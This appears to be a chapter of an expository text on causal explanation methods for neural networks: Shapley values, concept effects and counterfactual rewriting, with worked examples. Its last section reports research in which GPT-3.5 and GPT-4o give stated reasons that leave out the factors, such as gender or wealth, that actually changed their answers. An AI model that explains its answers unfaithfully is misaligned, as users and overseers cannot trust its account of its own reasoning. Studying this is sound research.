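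Small errors in these averages become large differences when a method keeps only the connections above some cutoff. The researchers repeatedly resampled their data with replacement and reran the search. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. It was higher for newly generated datasets (0.790) and for paraphrased prompts (0.799), which suggests that much of the instability comes from having too few distinct examples. Changing the settings could reduce the overlap further. In one model, averaging the scores differently and using a different replacement value produced a circuit with an index of only 0.086 when compared with the typical circuit.

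They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if the average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This is demanding for small circuits. If two ten-connection circuits share nine connections, their index is 9/11, or 0.82, which is just above the threshold. If they share eight, it drops to 8/12, or 0.67. The index also gives a connection that barely made the cutoff the same weight as the most important one. Reporting how often each connection recurs, along with its average effect, gives readers a better idea of which parts of the circuit are likely to reappear with a new set of prompts.

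## Setting input features and averaging the effect

The most direct intervention on a network changes one of its inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues built a general method on this idea in 2019, and they believed it was the first way of scoring a network's inputs to start from the theory of causation. In symbols, the individual causal effect of setting feature xᵢ to the value α in an input u is

y(u, do(xᵢ = α)) − y(u)

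If the change is tiny, dividing this effect by the size of the change gives the gradient, or slope, that many explanation methods report. Slopes can mislead where the output has levelled off. If a classifier already gives pneumonia a probability near 1, making the shadow slightly fainter may barely change its output, even though removing the shadow would change it greatly.

The average causal effect covers a whole population of inputs:

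ACE(xᵢ = α) = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

The researcher finds the first term by setting xᵢ to α in every input and averaging the outputs. The baseline is the average of that term over the feature's range, with every value equally likely. In Network C, the average output is 0.40 with the tag set to 1 and 0.50 with it set to 0. The baseline is therefore 0.45, and the effect is −0.05 when the tag is set to 1 and +0.05 when it is set to 0.

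This calculation leaves the other inputs at their usual values, so it relies on the assumption that inputs do not cause one another. For networks that take each output as a later input, Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead set the chosen input's value and run the network forward through every training sequence, so that the later inputs can change as a result.

### Approximating the average

Averaging over a large dataset for every feature and every value takes many runs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead estimate the average from a single point, the mean input μ with α in place of its ith entry. They use a second-order Taylor expansion:

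E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ)

Hⱼₖ is a second derivative of the output at μ, which measures how the slope for xⱼ changes as xₖ changes. The covariances come from the training data, except those involving xᵢ, which are zero because the intervention holds xᵢ fixed. The first-order terms vanish because deviations above and below the mean cancel. A faster way of computing the second-order term cut the time per calculation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds on a network trained on handwritten digits.

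The expansion is exact for a simple product such as ab, but it can fail for common types of network. Many use rectified linear units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The graph of such a unit has a kink but no curvature, so its second derivative contributes nothing. Suppose b is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the output is max(0, b − 0.5). The true average is 0.25, but the approximation gives 0, which is the output at the mean value of b. The paper's accuracy check shows that the fast version of the second-order term agrees almost perfectly with the exact version, but it does not measure the error from stopping at the second order. When runs take little compute, averaging over a random sample of real inputs is safer because its margin of error is known.

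### What the experiments found

The most informative experiment used artificial sequences of at least ten numbers. The first three numbers were close to 1 in one class and close to −1 in the other, and the rest were noise around 0. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one number at a time, learned to classify 98.94% of the sequences correctly. Integrated gradients, another method, scores inputs by adding up slopes along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one. It gave positive scores to all three informative numbers, while the average causal effect of the third was zero.

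To find out which method was right, they replaced each number with noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first number changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed nine, and replacing the third changed none. They concluded that the network never uses the third number. The evidence fits that conclusion but does not prove it, because the three numbers carry the same information. A network that used all three could still give the same answer when any one was replaced, and replacing even the first changed only 0.2% of predictions. A better test would replace the first two numbers with noise and then vary the third.

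Other experiments checked the scores against what was already known about the data. In a network that identifies iris species, small petals favoured one species and large petals another, as in a simple decision tree. In a network trained on flight records, the scores for a flight that landed on a slippery runway pointed to the aircraft's acceleration, pitch and roll in the preceding seven seconds, which matched the flight recorder's report. These results make the method plausible, but scores that match known facts are weak evidence of how a network works, because it could reach the right answers in another way.

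### When the effect of one input depends on another

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also use the function y = ab to criticise integrated gradients. With a baseline of (2, 2), the method scores the input a at about 3.5 for (3, 5) and about 51 for (3, 100). They call this misleading because a has the same value and baseline in both cases, so in their view the entire change in y comes from b.

That is true of the step from (3, 5) to (3, 100), in which only b changes. But integrated gradients compares each input with (2, 2), and a changes in both of those comparisons. Raising a from 2 to 3 adds 2 to the output if b is still at its baseline, 5 if b is 5 and 100 if b is 100. The scores for a differ because its effect depends on b. The score of 3.5 is halfway between 2 and 5, and the score of 51 is halfway between 2 and 100.

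The average causal effect of *a* is the same for both inputs because it averages over *b*. Setting *a* to 3 produces an average output of 3 × E[*b*], regardless of the value of *b* in a particular input. This is a sensible measure for the population, but it can miss a cause completely. If *b* averages zero, the average effect is zero for every value of *a*, even though changing *a* changes the output whenever *b* is not zero.

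The same failure occurs with exclusive-or, the earlier example in which the output is 1 when exactly one of two coin flips is 1. Each bit is a mixed cause whose effects cancel in the average, so both score zero at every setting, although together they determine the output. Flipping either bit always changes the output by 1, up or down, so the average absolute effect is 1. Either that figure or a separate average for each value of the other bit would show that both bits are causes.

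Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, try to show that averaging can cancel an effect, using the product of two fair bits, but their calculation is wrong for bits that are 0 or 1. The product then averages 0.5 when the first bit is 1 and 0 when that bit is 0, so the effect does not cancel. It does cancel if each bit is −1 or 1. The scale of a network's inputs can therefore determine whether an average effect is visible.

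Separate averages become impractical as inputs multiply. With 20 binary inputs, each one has 524,288 possible contexts.

### Shapley values

One way to summarise so many contexts comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a network, the members are the inputs and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Imagine revealing the inputs one at a time in a random order. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output at the moment of its reveal:

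φᵢ = Σ w(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The sum runs over every set S that excludes i, and the weight w(S) is the probability that exactly those inputs come before i in a random order. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists the properties that only this rule satisfies together. The values add up to the total. An input that never changes v gets zero, and two inputs that always change v equally get equal values. The values for a weighted sum of two games are the weighted sum of their separate values.

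For y = ab with the baseline (2, 2) and the input (3, 100), changing a adds 2 if a is changed before b and 100 if it is changed after. The Shapley value of a is the average, 51, which is also its integrated-gradients score. The inputs to exclusive-or no longer score zero. When the output is 1, revealing the first bit leaves the expected output at ½ and revealing the second raises it to 1. Each bit is revealed second half the time and so gets ¼, as Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Shapley Values*. When the output is 0, each gets −¼. Averaging these signed values over the population would make them cancel again, so a summary should use their absolute values.

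### How to fill in the missing inputs

A network cannot run with an input missing, so computing v(S) requires substitutes for the unknown inputs. Marginal sampling draws them from the dataset as a whole. Conditional sampling draws them only from cases that match the known inputs:

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S]

Janzing and colleagues compare the two for the function f = x₁, which ignores its second input. The inputs are binary and always equal to each other, and each is 1 half the time.

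| Known inputs | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ only | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ only | x₂, which equals x₁ | ½ |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

Under conditional sampling, revealing x₂ first changes the expected output by x₁ − ½, and revealing it second changes nothing. The Shapley value of x₂ is therefore half of x₁ − ½, which is ¼ when both inputs are 1 and −¼ when both are 0. The unused input gets the same credit as the used one. Under marginal sampling, revealing x₂ never changes the expected output, so its Shapley value is 0.

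The scan classifiers show how much the two methods can differ on less extreme data. The table gives the Shapley values for a scan with both a shadow and a tag.

| | Shadow, marginal | Tag, marginal | Shadow, conditional | Tag, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | +0.40 | 0 | +0.28 | +0.12 |
| Network C | +0.40 | −0.05 | +0.265 | +0.085 |

Conditional sampling credits the tag in Network A, which ignores it, and gives the wrong sign to its effect in Network C.

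Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal sampling is the correct choice because the marginal average is the interventional one, E[f | do(X_S = x_S)]. They were criticising the theory behind SHAP, the software that popularised Shapley values in machine learning. SHAP's creators had proposed conditional sampling and treated marginal sampling as a convenient approximation to it. Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop others from modifying the approximation to bring it closer to conditional sampling.

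*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* explains the source of the spurious credit. With two inputs, the conditional value is the average of the values under two causal assumptions, that the first input causes the second and that the second causes the first. In Network A, the tag would get 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24 if tags caused shadows and 0 if shadows caused tags, which gives the conditional value of 0.12. Neither assumption is true of the hospital, where the severity of the illness causes both the tag and the shadow.

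This is a strong objection to reading conditional values as effects, but not to every use of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes marginal values, which describe how the prediction would change if someone forced an input to a different value, from conditional values, which describe how the expected prediction changes once someone observes the input. A clerk who sees only the tag can make a better guess at Network A's output. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, defends conditional sampling on these grounds and describes the choice as "not a settled matter", since the methods estimate different quantities. For a claim about what the network computes, an unused input should get zero, and only marginal sampling guarantees that.

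### Inputs that could not exist

The guarantee has a drawback, because marginal sampling combines values from different cases and some of the combinations are impossible. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* gives the example of a person under 16 who holds a driving licence. A network has had no training on such cases, so its response to them may be arbitrary, but it still has full weight in the average.

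If the two inputs are always equal, the function x₁ × x₂ gives the same output as f = x₁ on every case that can occur. Marginal sampling still gives the two functions different Shapley values for the input (1, 1). They are ½ and 0 for f = x₁, and ¼ and ¼ for the product. The values differ only because the functions respond differently to (1, 0), which never occurs. Conditional sampling gives ¼ and ¼ for both functions because it cannot distinguish between functions that agree on all real data. The marginal values correctly describe the two formulas, but the difference may not matter to a user who will only encounter matching inputs.

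According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), marginal methods overemphasise a model's algebraic structure at the expense of the statistical structure. One compromise keeps the intervention but discards unrealistic combinations. *RelShap* (2026) describes a version in which a separate classifier checks whether each completed input lies near the real data, so the explanation depends on the quality of that classifier. If the compromise allowed only (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the example above, knowing x₂ would determine x₁, and the unused input would again receive a credit of ¼. When inputs are strongly dependent, excluding unrealistic inputs conflicts with giving unused inputs no credit.

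People who read the explanations may prefer the less realistic method. In an audit reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated several kinds of Shapley explanation. They gave the highest clarity rating to one that samples every missing input independently, which creates even more impossible combinations than ordinary marginal sampling. This does not settle which method to use, because a clear explanation can still be inaccurate.

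### When one input influences another

Heskes and colleagues reject a different part of the argument for marginal sampling, its separation of the network's input values from the real-world features they represent. They want an explanation to include the causal links between features. Suppose a network receives the season (x₁) and the temperature (x₂) and predicts bicycle rentals with the formula βx₂, which uses only the temperature. The season has no direct effect on the prediction, but in the world it has an indirect effect because it changes the temperature that the network receives.

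Causal Shapley values use v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], the model's expected output when the features in S are set to given values. The intervention is treated as a change in the world, so it can affect the other inputs. Suppose a model's inputs are season (x₁) and temperature, but its output doesn't depend on season. Both features average zero, and the expected temperature in season x₁ is αx₁. How much credit season receives depends on the method and on why the two inputs are correlated.

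| Type of Shapley value | x₁ causes x₂ | A hidden factor causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ |
| Causal | ½αβx₁ | 0 |
| Asymmetric causal | αβx₁ | 0 |

Asymmetric values allow only orders in which causes come before their effects. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) explains that a later feature can enter only after the gene that precedes it. The root cause therefore gets all the credit for its indirect effect.

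Heskes and colleagues tested the versions on real rental data, using a model built from decision trees. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October and 6,241 for a day in December, both at about 13 degrees Celsius. Marginal values explained the two predictions in almost the same way, mainly by the temperature. Asymmetric values attributed them mostly to the season, and causal values divided the credit between season and temperature. The causal explanation reflects a fact about the weather, that 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. An engineer who wants to know which input the model responds to would still need the marginal values.

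Asymmetric values are also sensitive to assumptions that should not matter. In the exclusive-or example, suppose the first bit comes before the second without influencing it. When the output is 1, this ordering changes the asymmetric values from ¼ each to 0 and ½. This is a counterexample to the claim in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* that the order makes no difference once the features are treated as independent.

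In an ordinary neural network no input feeds into another, so inputs can only affect the output directly. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, add trainable connections between inputs, following a causal graph that the researcher supplies. During part of training, the network computes the affected inputs from their causes, and a penalty keeps the computed values close to the real ones. In a network that predicts income, social background could then have an indirect effect through education. The distinction matters for fairness because a direct effect would be harder to justify.

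Let x* be the baseline value of an input and x its new value. The direct effect is the change in output when the input moves from x* to x while the inputs it influences keep their baseline values. The indirect effect is the change in output when the input stays at x* while the others take the values they would have under x. Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the two, but this fails when the inputs interact. Suppose the output is xz, where z copies x, and x changes from 0 to 1. The output rises from 0 to 1, yet the direct effect is 1 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0 and the indirect effect is 0 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 0. Heskes and colleagues avoid this by measuring the indirect effect with the input at its new value, which makes it 1.

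### Intrinsic contributions

Part of a temperature reading's influence comes from the season. Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, separate the influence a feature inherits from the influence it adds. In their relay-race analogy, runner B receives the baton late and hands it over even later, and B's intrinsic contribution is only the additional delay.

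To calculate this, they express each feature in terms of independent noise variables, one per feature, and measure how much of the variance in the network's output each noise variable accounts for. If the season accounts for 80% of the variance in temperature and the output is proportional to temperature, the intrinsic contributions are 80% for the season and 20% for the temperature, even though the network does not use the season as an input. Variance is never negative, so effects in opposite directions cannot cancel. In the exclusive-or example, each bit contributes half of the variance if neither comes before the other in the assumed causal order.

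The method needs a known causal graph and no hidden common causes. The hospital example breaks the second condition, because illness severity is not an input to the classifier. The method also needs a second model, trained to reproduce how the features arise from their noise variables, and errors in that model carry over into the explanation.

Saha and colleagues tested the rankings by keeping the features that each method rated most important, setting the rest to zero and measuring how much the output changed. A smaller change suggests a better ranking. The two versions of their method beat the best competing method by about 7% on car fuel consumption data and by about 6% on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. On synthetic data they tied with almost every competitor. But setting features to zero can itself create unrealistic inputs, and the test measures the network's direct response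 to its inputs rather than their intrinsic contributions.

### Explaining a disease and explaining its predictor

Martin and Haufe's proposal shows how easily a question about the world can replace a question about the network. In their example, a patient takes a blood-glucose test for diabetes after eating breakfast. Both the disease and the carbohydrates in the meal raise the glucose reading. Conditional Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative role, as if a large breakfast made diabetes less likely. This happens because a large breakfast could also explain a high reading. Statisticians call this collider bias, which comes from conditioning on a variable that two causes both affect.

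With their remedy, cc-Shapley, the analyst observes the feature of interest but sets the others by intervention. Setting the glucose reading cuts its link to the disease, so carbohydrates provide no information about diabetes and get a value of zero, which is correct as a claim about the disease.

A good classifier, however, must use the information about breakfast. Under the paper's equation, a reading of 125 implies a 99% probability of diabetes after 10 grams of carbohydrate and a 3% probability after 60 grams. If someone changes only the carbohydrate field from 10 to 60, an accurate network's output should drop sharply. Such a network does respond negatively to carbohydrates, so an explanation of it that scored them at zero would be wrong.

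### Tests that retrain the network

Retraining also avoids unrealistic inputs. The researcher removes a feature from the data, trains a new network and measures how much accuracy falls. Each network then receives only the kind of data it was trained on. But the comparison involves two networks, and the second can learn to use whatever features remain. If two inputs are always equal and the original network uses only x₁, a new network trained without x₁ can use x₂ and be just as accurate. x₁ would therefore appear unimportant, although the original network's output depended on it entirely.

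Averaging over subsets of features changes the answer again. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish a feature's contribution when all the others are available from its Shapley value, which also counts subsets where some or all of the others are missing. Each of the two identical inputs adds nothing when the other is available, but either is useful alone, so Shapley values based on prediction error divide the credit equally between them.

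Saha and colleagues used a small-scale form of retraining to examine a disagreement between methods on COMPAS. One version of their method ranked recidivism first, while most other methods put more weight on the number of prior offences. They trained a separate classifier on each feature alone. The F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one measure of accuracy, were 0.8972 for age, 0.8964 for recidivism and 0.8912 for prior offences. The gaps are small and age came first, so the scores give little support to either ranking. The scores also measure what each feature can predict by itself, which may differ from how the original network used it.

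### Precision and stability

Recent work has made Shapley values more precise, but researchers must still choose an estimand. Gnasso developed confidence intervals for a conditional version that measures how much each feature reduces the error in guessing the network's output. In a simulation with 500 cases, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value between 91% and 96% of the time. The simulation's five inputs were independent, so marginal and conditional sampling were equivalent. With the two identical binary inputs and f = x₁, the true value of this measure is ⅛ for both inputs. Enough data would therefore produce a narrow interval around ⅛ even for x₂, which the network never uses.

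The estimand also depends on the data that supply the substitute values. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that random samples from the training data approximate one set of Shapley values, while a summary made by clustering the data defines another. Taking more random samples reduces the error in approximating the first set but cannot make the two sets match.

Changing the sampling method does not fix unstable rankings either. When two inputs are nearly copies of each other, retraining can shift a network's reliance from one to the other and reverse their order of importance, with no loss of accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that conditional Shapley values have the same problem. Its experiment found that two modes of the SHAP software required the same difference between the inputs' true effects before their rankings became stable. The software only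 approximates the theoretical values, so the proof is the stronger evidence. A ranking that changes after retraining may still be correct for each network, since the networks differ.

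## Changing a whole concept in a text or image

The scanner tag was a single input, so an analyst could erase it without touching anything else. But many questions about networks concern concepts spread across many inputs. A photograph conveys a person's gender through thousands of pixels, and a job application can convey it through a name, a pronoun or the applicant's old school. Changing one of these may leave the concept intact, and changing all of them is likely to alter something else.

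Concepts also occur together. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) imagine a set of photographs in which the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8. A classifier that recognises bicycles only from the bicycles themselves would still give higher bicycle scores, on average, to photographs containing cars.

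### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues treat the concepts as causes of the image and the image as the cause of the output. The second link is the network itself, which the analyst can run. The first link is a process g that turns concepts into pixels, such as photography. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect on the output f is

CaCE(C, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

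where I is the image. This is an average causal effect like those of single inputs, but its value depends on g. Pasting a cut-out car into a photograph and photographing a street after someone parks a car there are different interventions, and a network may respond to them differently. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same. If two concepts exclude each other, such as "indoors" and "outdoors", no such change exists.

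To estimate a concept's effect, a researcher makes a second version of each text or image that differs only in that concept, checks that nothing else changed, runs the network on both versions and averages the differences in output. Nearly all the difficulty is in making and checking the pairs.

Goyal and colleagues first used images simple enough to form pairs that differed only in colour. Each image contained one red or green bar, and a network learned to classify the bar as horizontal or vertical. A program drew the images, so it could redraw any bar in the other colour without changing anything else. The table compares the true effect of colour with two scores that don't use pairs. The first is the difference between the average outputs for red and green bars. The second, TCAV, uses a direction in the network's activations that separates images with the concept from images without it.

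| Share of red among horizontal and vertical bars | True effect of colour | Difference between averages | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the network did not use colour. The difference of 0.21 comes from the dataset. If the two classes are equally common, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so a network that used only orientation would show a difference of about 0.20. TCAV's high score, though on a different scale, would also lead a reader to think that colour mattered.

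### Making pairs of images

No program can redraw a real photograph so exactly. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a generative network that produces an image from a class label, a concept label and a set of random numbers that determine everything else. Switching only the concept label gives a pair of images, one with the concept and one without. In one test on photographs of faces, 95% of the women and 5% of the men in the training set wore glasses. Removing the glasses from one image lowered the classifier's probability of "woman" from 0.88 to 0.40.

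The estimates depended heavily on how the researchers used the generator. When it produced both images of each pair from scratch, the estimated effect of colour in the last row of the table was 0.59, almost exactly right. When it redrew an existing image in the other colour, the estimate was 0.30. In the middle row, redrawing gave an estimate of 0.04, while the real effect was 0.39.

Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks for cases where the true effect is unknown. Changing the class itself, such as turning a handwritten 7 into a 3, should have a large effect. Changing a label that the researchers assigned by coin flip should have almost no effect, and in their test on coloured digits the effect was 0.003. Failing either check is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but estimates that pass both could still be wrong, because the generator could have learned to add a car whenever it adds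 a bicycle.

Researchers also disagree about what a perfect pair would look like. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) distinguishes edits that change only the target attribute from edits that carry the change through to related ones, such as beards and baldness, and favours the second kind. In *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026), an intervention on gender should likewise change facial hair and leave the rest of the image unchanged. The choice depends on which effect is being estimated. Holding the beard fixed measures the direct effect of the other signs of gender, while letting it change measures the total effect. The direct effect better shows which signs the network responds to, but measuring it may require images unlike any in the network's training data.

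### Restaurant reviews that people edited

Text has an advantage over images, because people can write the second version themselves. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid workers to change one aspect at a time: the food, the service, the ambiance or the noise. For example, a worker might turn a complaint about a rude waiter into praise for a friendly one, or remove any mention of the waiter, and leave the rest of the review alone. The resulting collection had 15,089 texts. Five people then judged what each text said about the aspects, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of cases, the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

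The pairs show how an aspect affects the ratings that human readers gave and the ratings that a network predicted. The table gives both effects for changes from negative to positive. The network is a version of BERT that the researchers trained to predict the star ratings.

| Aspect | Effect on human ratings (stars) | Effect on BERT's ratings (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
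| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets well aligned, and their order is the same. But BERT responded about 45% more strongly to service than the human readers did, which its accuracy alone would not have shown.

The benchmark was mainly meant to test explanation methods that estimate such effects without seeing the edited review. As a baseline, the researchers found a real review with the same aspect labels as the edited one and used BERT's output for that review instead. The table shows the errors for some of the methods. Overall distance covers both the direction and size of the predicted effect, and lower is better.

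| Method | Overall distance | Error in direction | Error in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching review (baseline) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner, a regression on the aspect labels | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP, which removes a concept from the activations | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP, a Shapley method for concepts | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

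No method beat the baseline on all three measures, and TCAV and ConceptSHAP predicted the direction of an effect no better than random guessing. But the comparison was uneven, because the baseline and S-Learner received the intended change and a predicted label for every aspect, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP received neither. The results are therefore stronger evidence that comparing similar texts is useful than that any particular method is worthless.

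Human edits have flaws too. In one pair from the benchmark, a worker who was asked to make the ambiance negative wrote that they hated an afternoon at a restaurant, and a worker who was asked to hide the ambiance wrote that they loved it. Both texts passed the check, because most readers could not tell from the second what the ambiance was like. But the edit also reversed the verdict on the whole visit, which the check could not detect because it covered only the listed aspects. The rating rose from one star to five, and anyone using this pair would attribute the four-star difference to the ambiance.

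Abraham and colleagues measured how much the editor matters by comparing 176 pairs of edits, each pair made to the same review with the same goal. The ratings within most pairs differed by no more than one star. Averaging over many reviews reduces this noise, but one star is as large as the entire effect of service on human ratings, so the estimate for a single review is much less reliable.

### Edits by language models

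Editing every text by hand is slow, so researchers now usually ask a language model to do it. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT which concept to change and which confounding concepts to hold fixed. On the restaurant reviews, the average error across five classifiers was 0.30, compared with 0.58 for the matching baseline. Averaging over ten rewrites of each review reduced the error to 0.28.

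A newer benchmark, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), reversed this result. The researchers wrote structural causal models for job applications, descriptions of symptoms and interviews with nurses about workplace violence, then generated texts from them. In the job applications, gender affects education and work experience, which in turn affect the applicant's quality. To make a pair of texts, the researchers keep all the random factors, change one concept and recompute the concepts that depend on it. GPT-4o then writes the new text from the updated list of concepts, using the same outline and the same invented background for the author. On this benchmark, edits by language models had an average error of 0.55, and the best matching method had an error of 0.34. Matching also put two effects in the right order 74% of the time, compared with 49% for the edits, which is about the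 same as guessing.

Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on the restaurant reviews because they imitate human edits well, and human edits were the standard of comparison. In the new benchmark, an editor would have to work out which degree this applicant would have earned under the researchers' equations, but the original text does not contain that information. Genuine examples from the same process at least reflect the equations on average.

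The new standard is also imperfect, because the effects it treats as true may include some effects of wording. GPT-4o writes without random sampling, so the same list of concepts always produces the same text, but changing one item in the list can still alter the wording of unrelated sentences.

Toker and colleagues also measured how strongly each classifier responded to each concept, by adding up the absolute changes in its output probabilities. They report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are less sensitive to race, gender and age than smaller models trained on the benchmark, and suggest that the developers' safety training is responsible. In their own results, however, changing a nurse's race moved GPT-4o's predictions of workplace violence by 0.724, more than any other model's and well above the 0.484 that the equations imply. A simpler explanation for the general pattern is that the smaller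 models had learned from data in which these traits affected the outcome, and the other two had not.

### When a rewrite changes something else

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how unrequested edits bias an estimate of an attribute's effect. The paper studies reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. GPT-4o, used to edit the text, corrects spelling mistakes even when told to change something else. To measure the resulting bias, the researchers chose an attribute that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to reviews that start with one.

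One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, fixed the typos along the way, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two would suggest that starting with a vowel costs 2 points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to start with a vowel again. The typos did not return, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. For an answer that originally has the attribute, the two estimates are

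single rewrite: R(original) − R(rewrite)

double rewrite: R(rewrite of the rewrite) − R(rewrite)

where R is the score. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the correct average effect under two conditions. The editor's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the attribute's effect. Typo correction satisfies the first condition because GPT-4o does it in both directions, but changes in length may not.

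### A control edit for length

Suppose a classifier scores letters of application by the formula

score = 0.30 + 0.04C + 0.002L

where C is 1 if the tone is confident and 0 if it is hesitant, and L is the number of words. The true effect of a confident tone is 0.04. A researcher asks a language model to make a hesitant letter confident, and the model also adds 30 words. As a control, the researcher asks for another version that keeps the hesitant tone but is just as long as the confident one.

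| Version | Tone (C) | Words (L) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Confident rewrite | 1 | 130 | 0.60 |
| Control edit | 0 | 130 | 0.56 |

The confident rewrite scores 0.10 more than the original. The control edit, which changes the length but not the tone, scores 0.06 more, so 0.06 of the apparent effect came from length. Subtracting that leaves a true effect of 0.04 from the change of tone.

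Double rewriting would not have solved this problem if the language model removed the extra words when making the letter hesitant again. The researcher would then be comparing a confident letter of 130 words with a hesitant one of 100, and the estimate would still be 0.10. A control that reworded the letter without lengthening it would also have failed, because its score would have stayed at 0.50. The researcher therefore has to compare the originals with the rewrites, find out what else changed and make the same change in the control. If a confident tone raised the score more in longer letters, the subtraction would give the effect of tone at 130 words, which would be larger than its effect at 100.

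*Compared to What?* (2026) argues that prompts to language models routinely need such comparisons. A researcher can state a patient's gender in many ways, so "the effect of gender" does not specify a single intervention. The paper proposes testing whether changing the concept has a larger effect than harmless rewording.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2024) apply the same subtraction to a model's understanding of a question in *Beyond Surface Structure*. Hiding the 50 in "What is 50 times 20?" changes both the meaning and the form, while hiding "is" changes only the form. They take the share of correct answers that change after the first kind of edit and subtract the share that change after the second. The result is approximate because the two edits do not alter the form in exactly the same way.

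Control edits are especially important when the outcome measure cannot be negative, such as the share of answers that changed. Random effects of wording can only increase such a measure, so even a concept with no effect will appear to have one. These random effects tend to cancel when a researcher instead averages signed differences in score.

### Checking a model's stated reasons

Changing a concept can also test whether a language model's explanation of its answer is true. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age and skills but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never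 mentioned gender.

To turn this test into a measure, they first had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write versions with one concept changed or removed. The causal effect of a concept is the average distance between the model's answers to the changed and original questions:

CE = average of D_KL(answers to changed question ‖ answers to original question)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. A second number, EE, is how often the model's explanations imply that the concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question. It is 1 if the explanations mention concepts exactly in proportion to their effects, and negative if they tend to mention the concepts that matter least.

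The researchers used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, and collected 50 answers to each version. They used a statistical model that pooled information across similar concepts to reduce noise. The brackets show 90% intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
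| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the models is uncertain, but the individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asks which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that it could not tell, and explained that what the men were doing was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o frequently chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Its explanations never mentioned wealth, which had an effect of 0.64, but always mentioned the men's tasks, which had an effect of only 0.03. Matton and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training, which teaches models to avoid judging people by social group.

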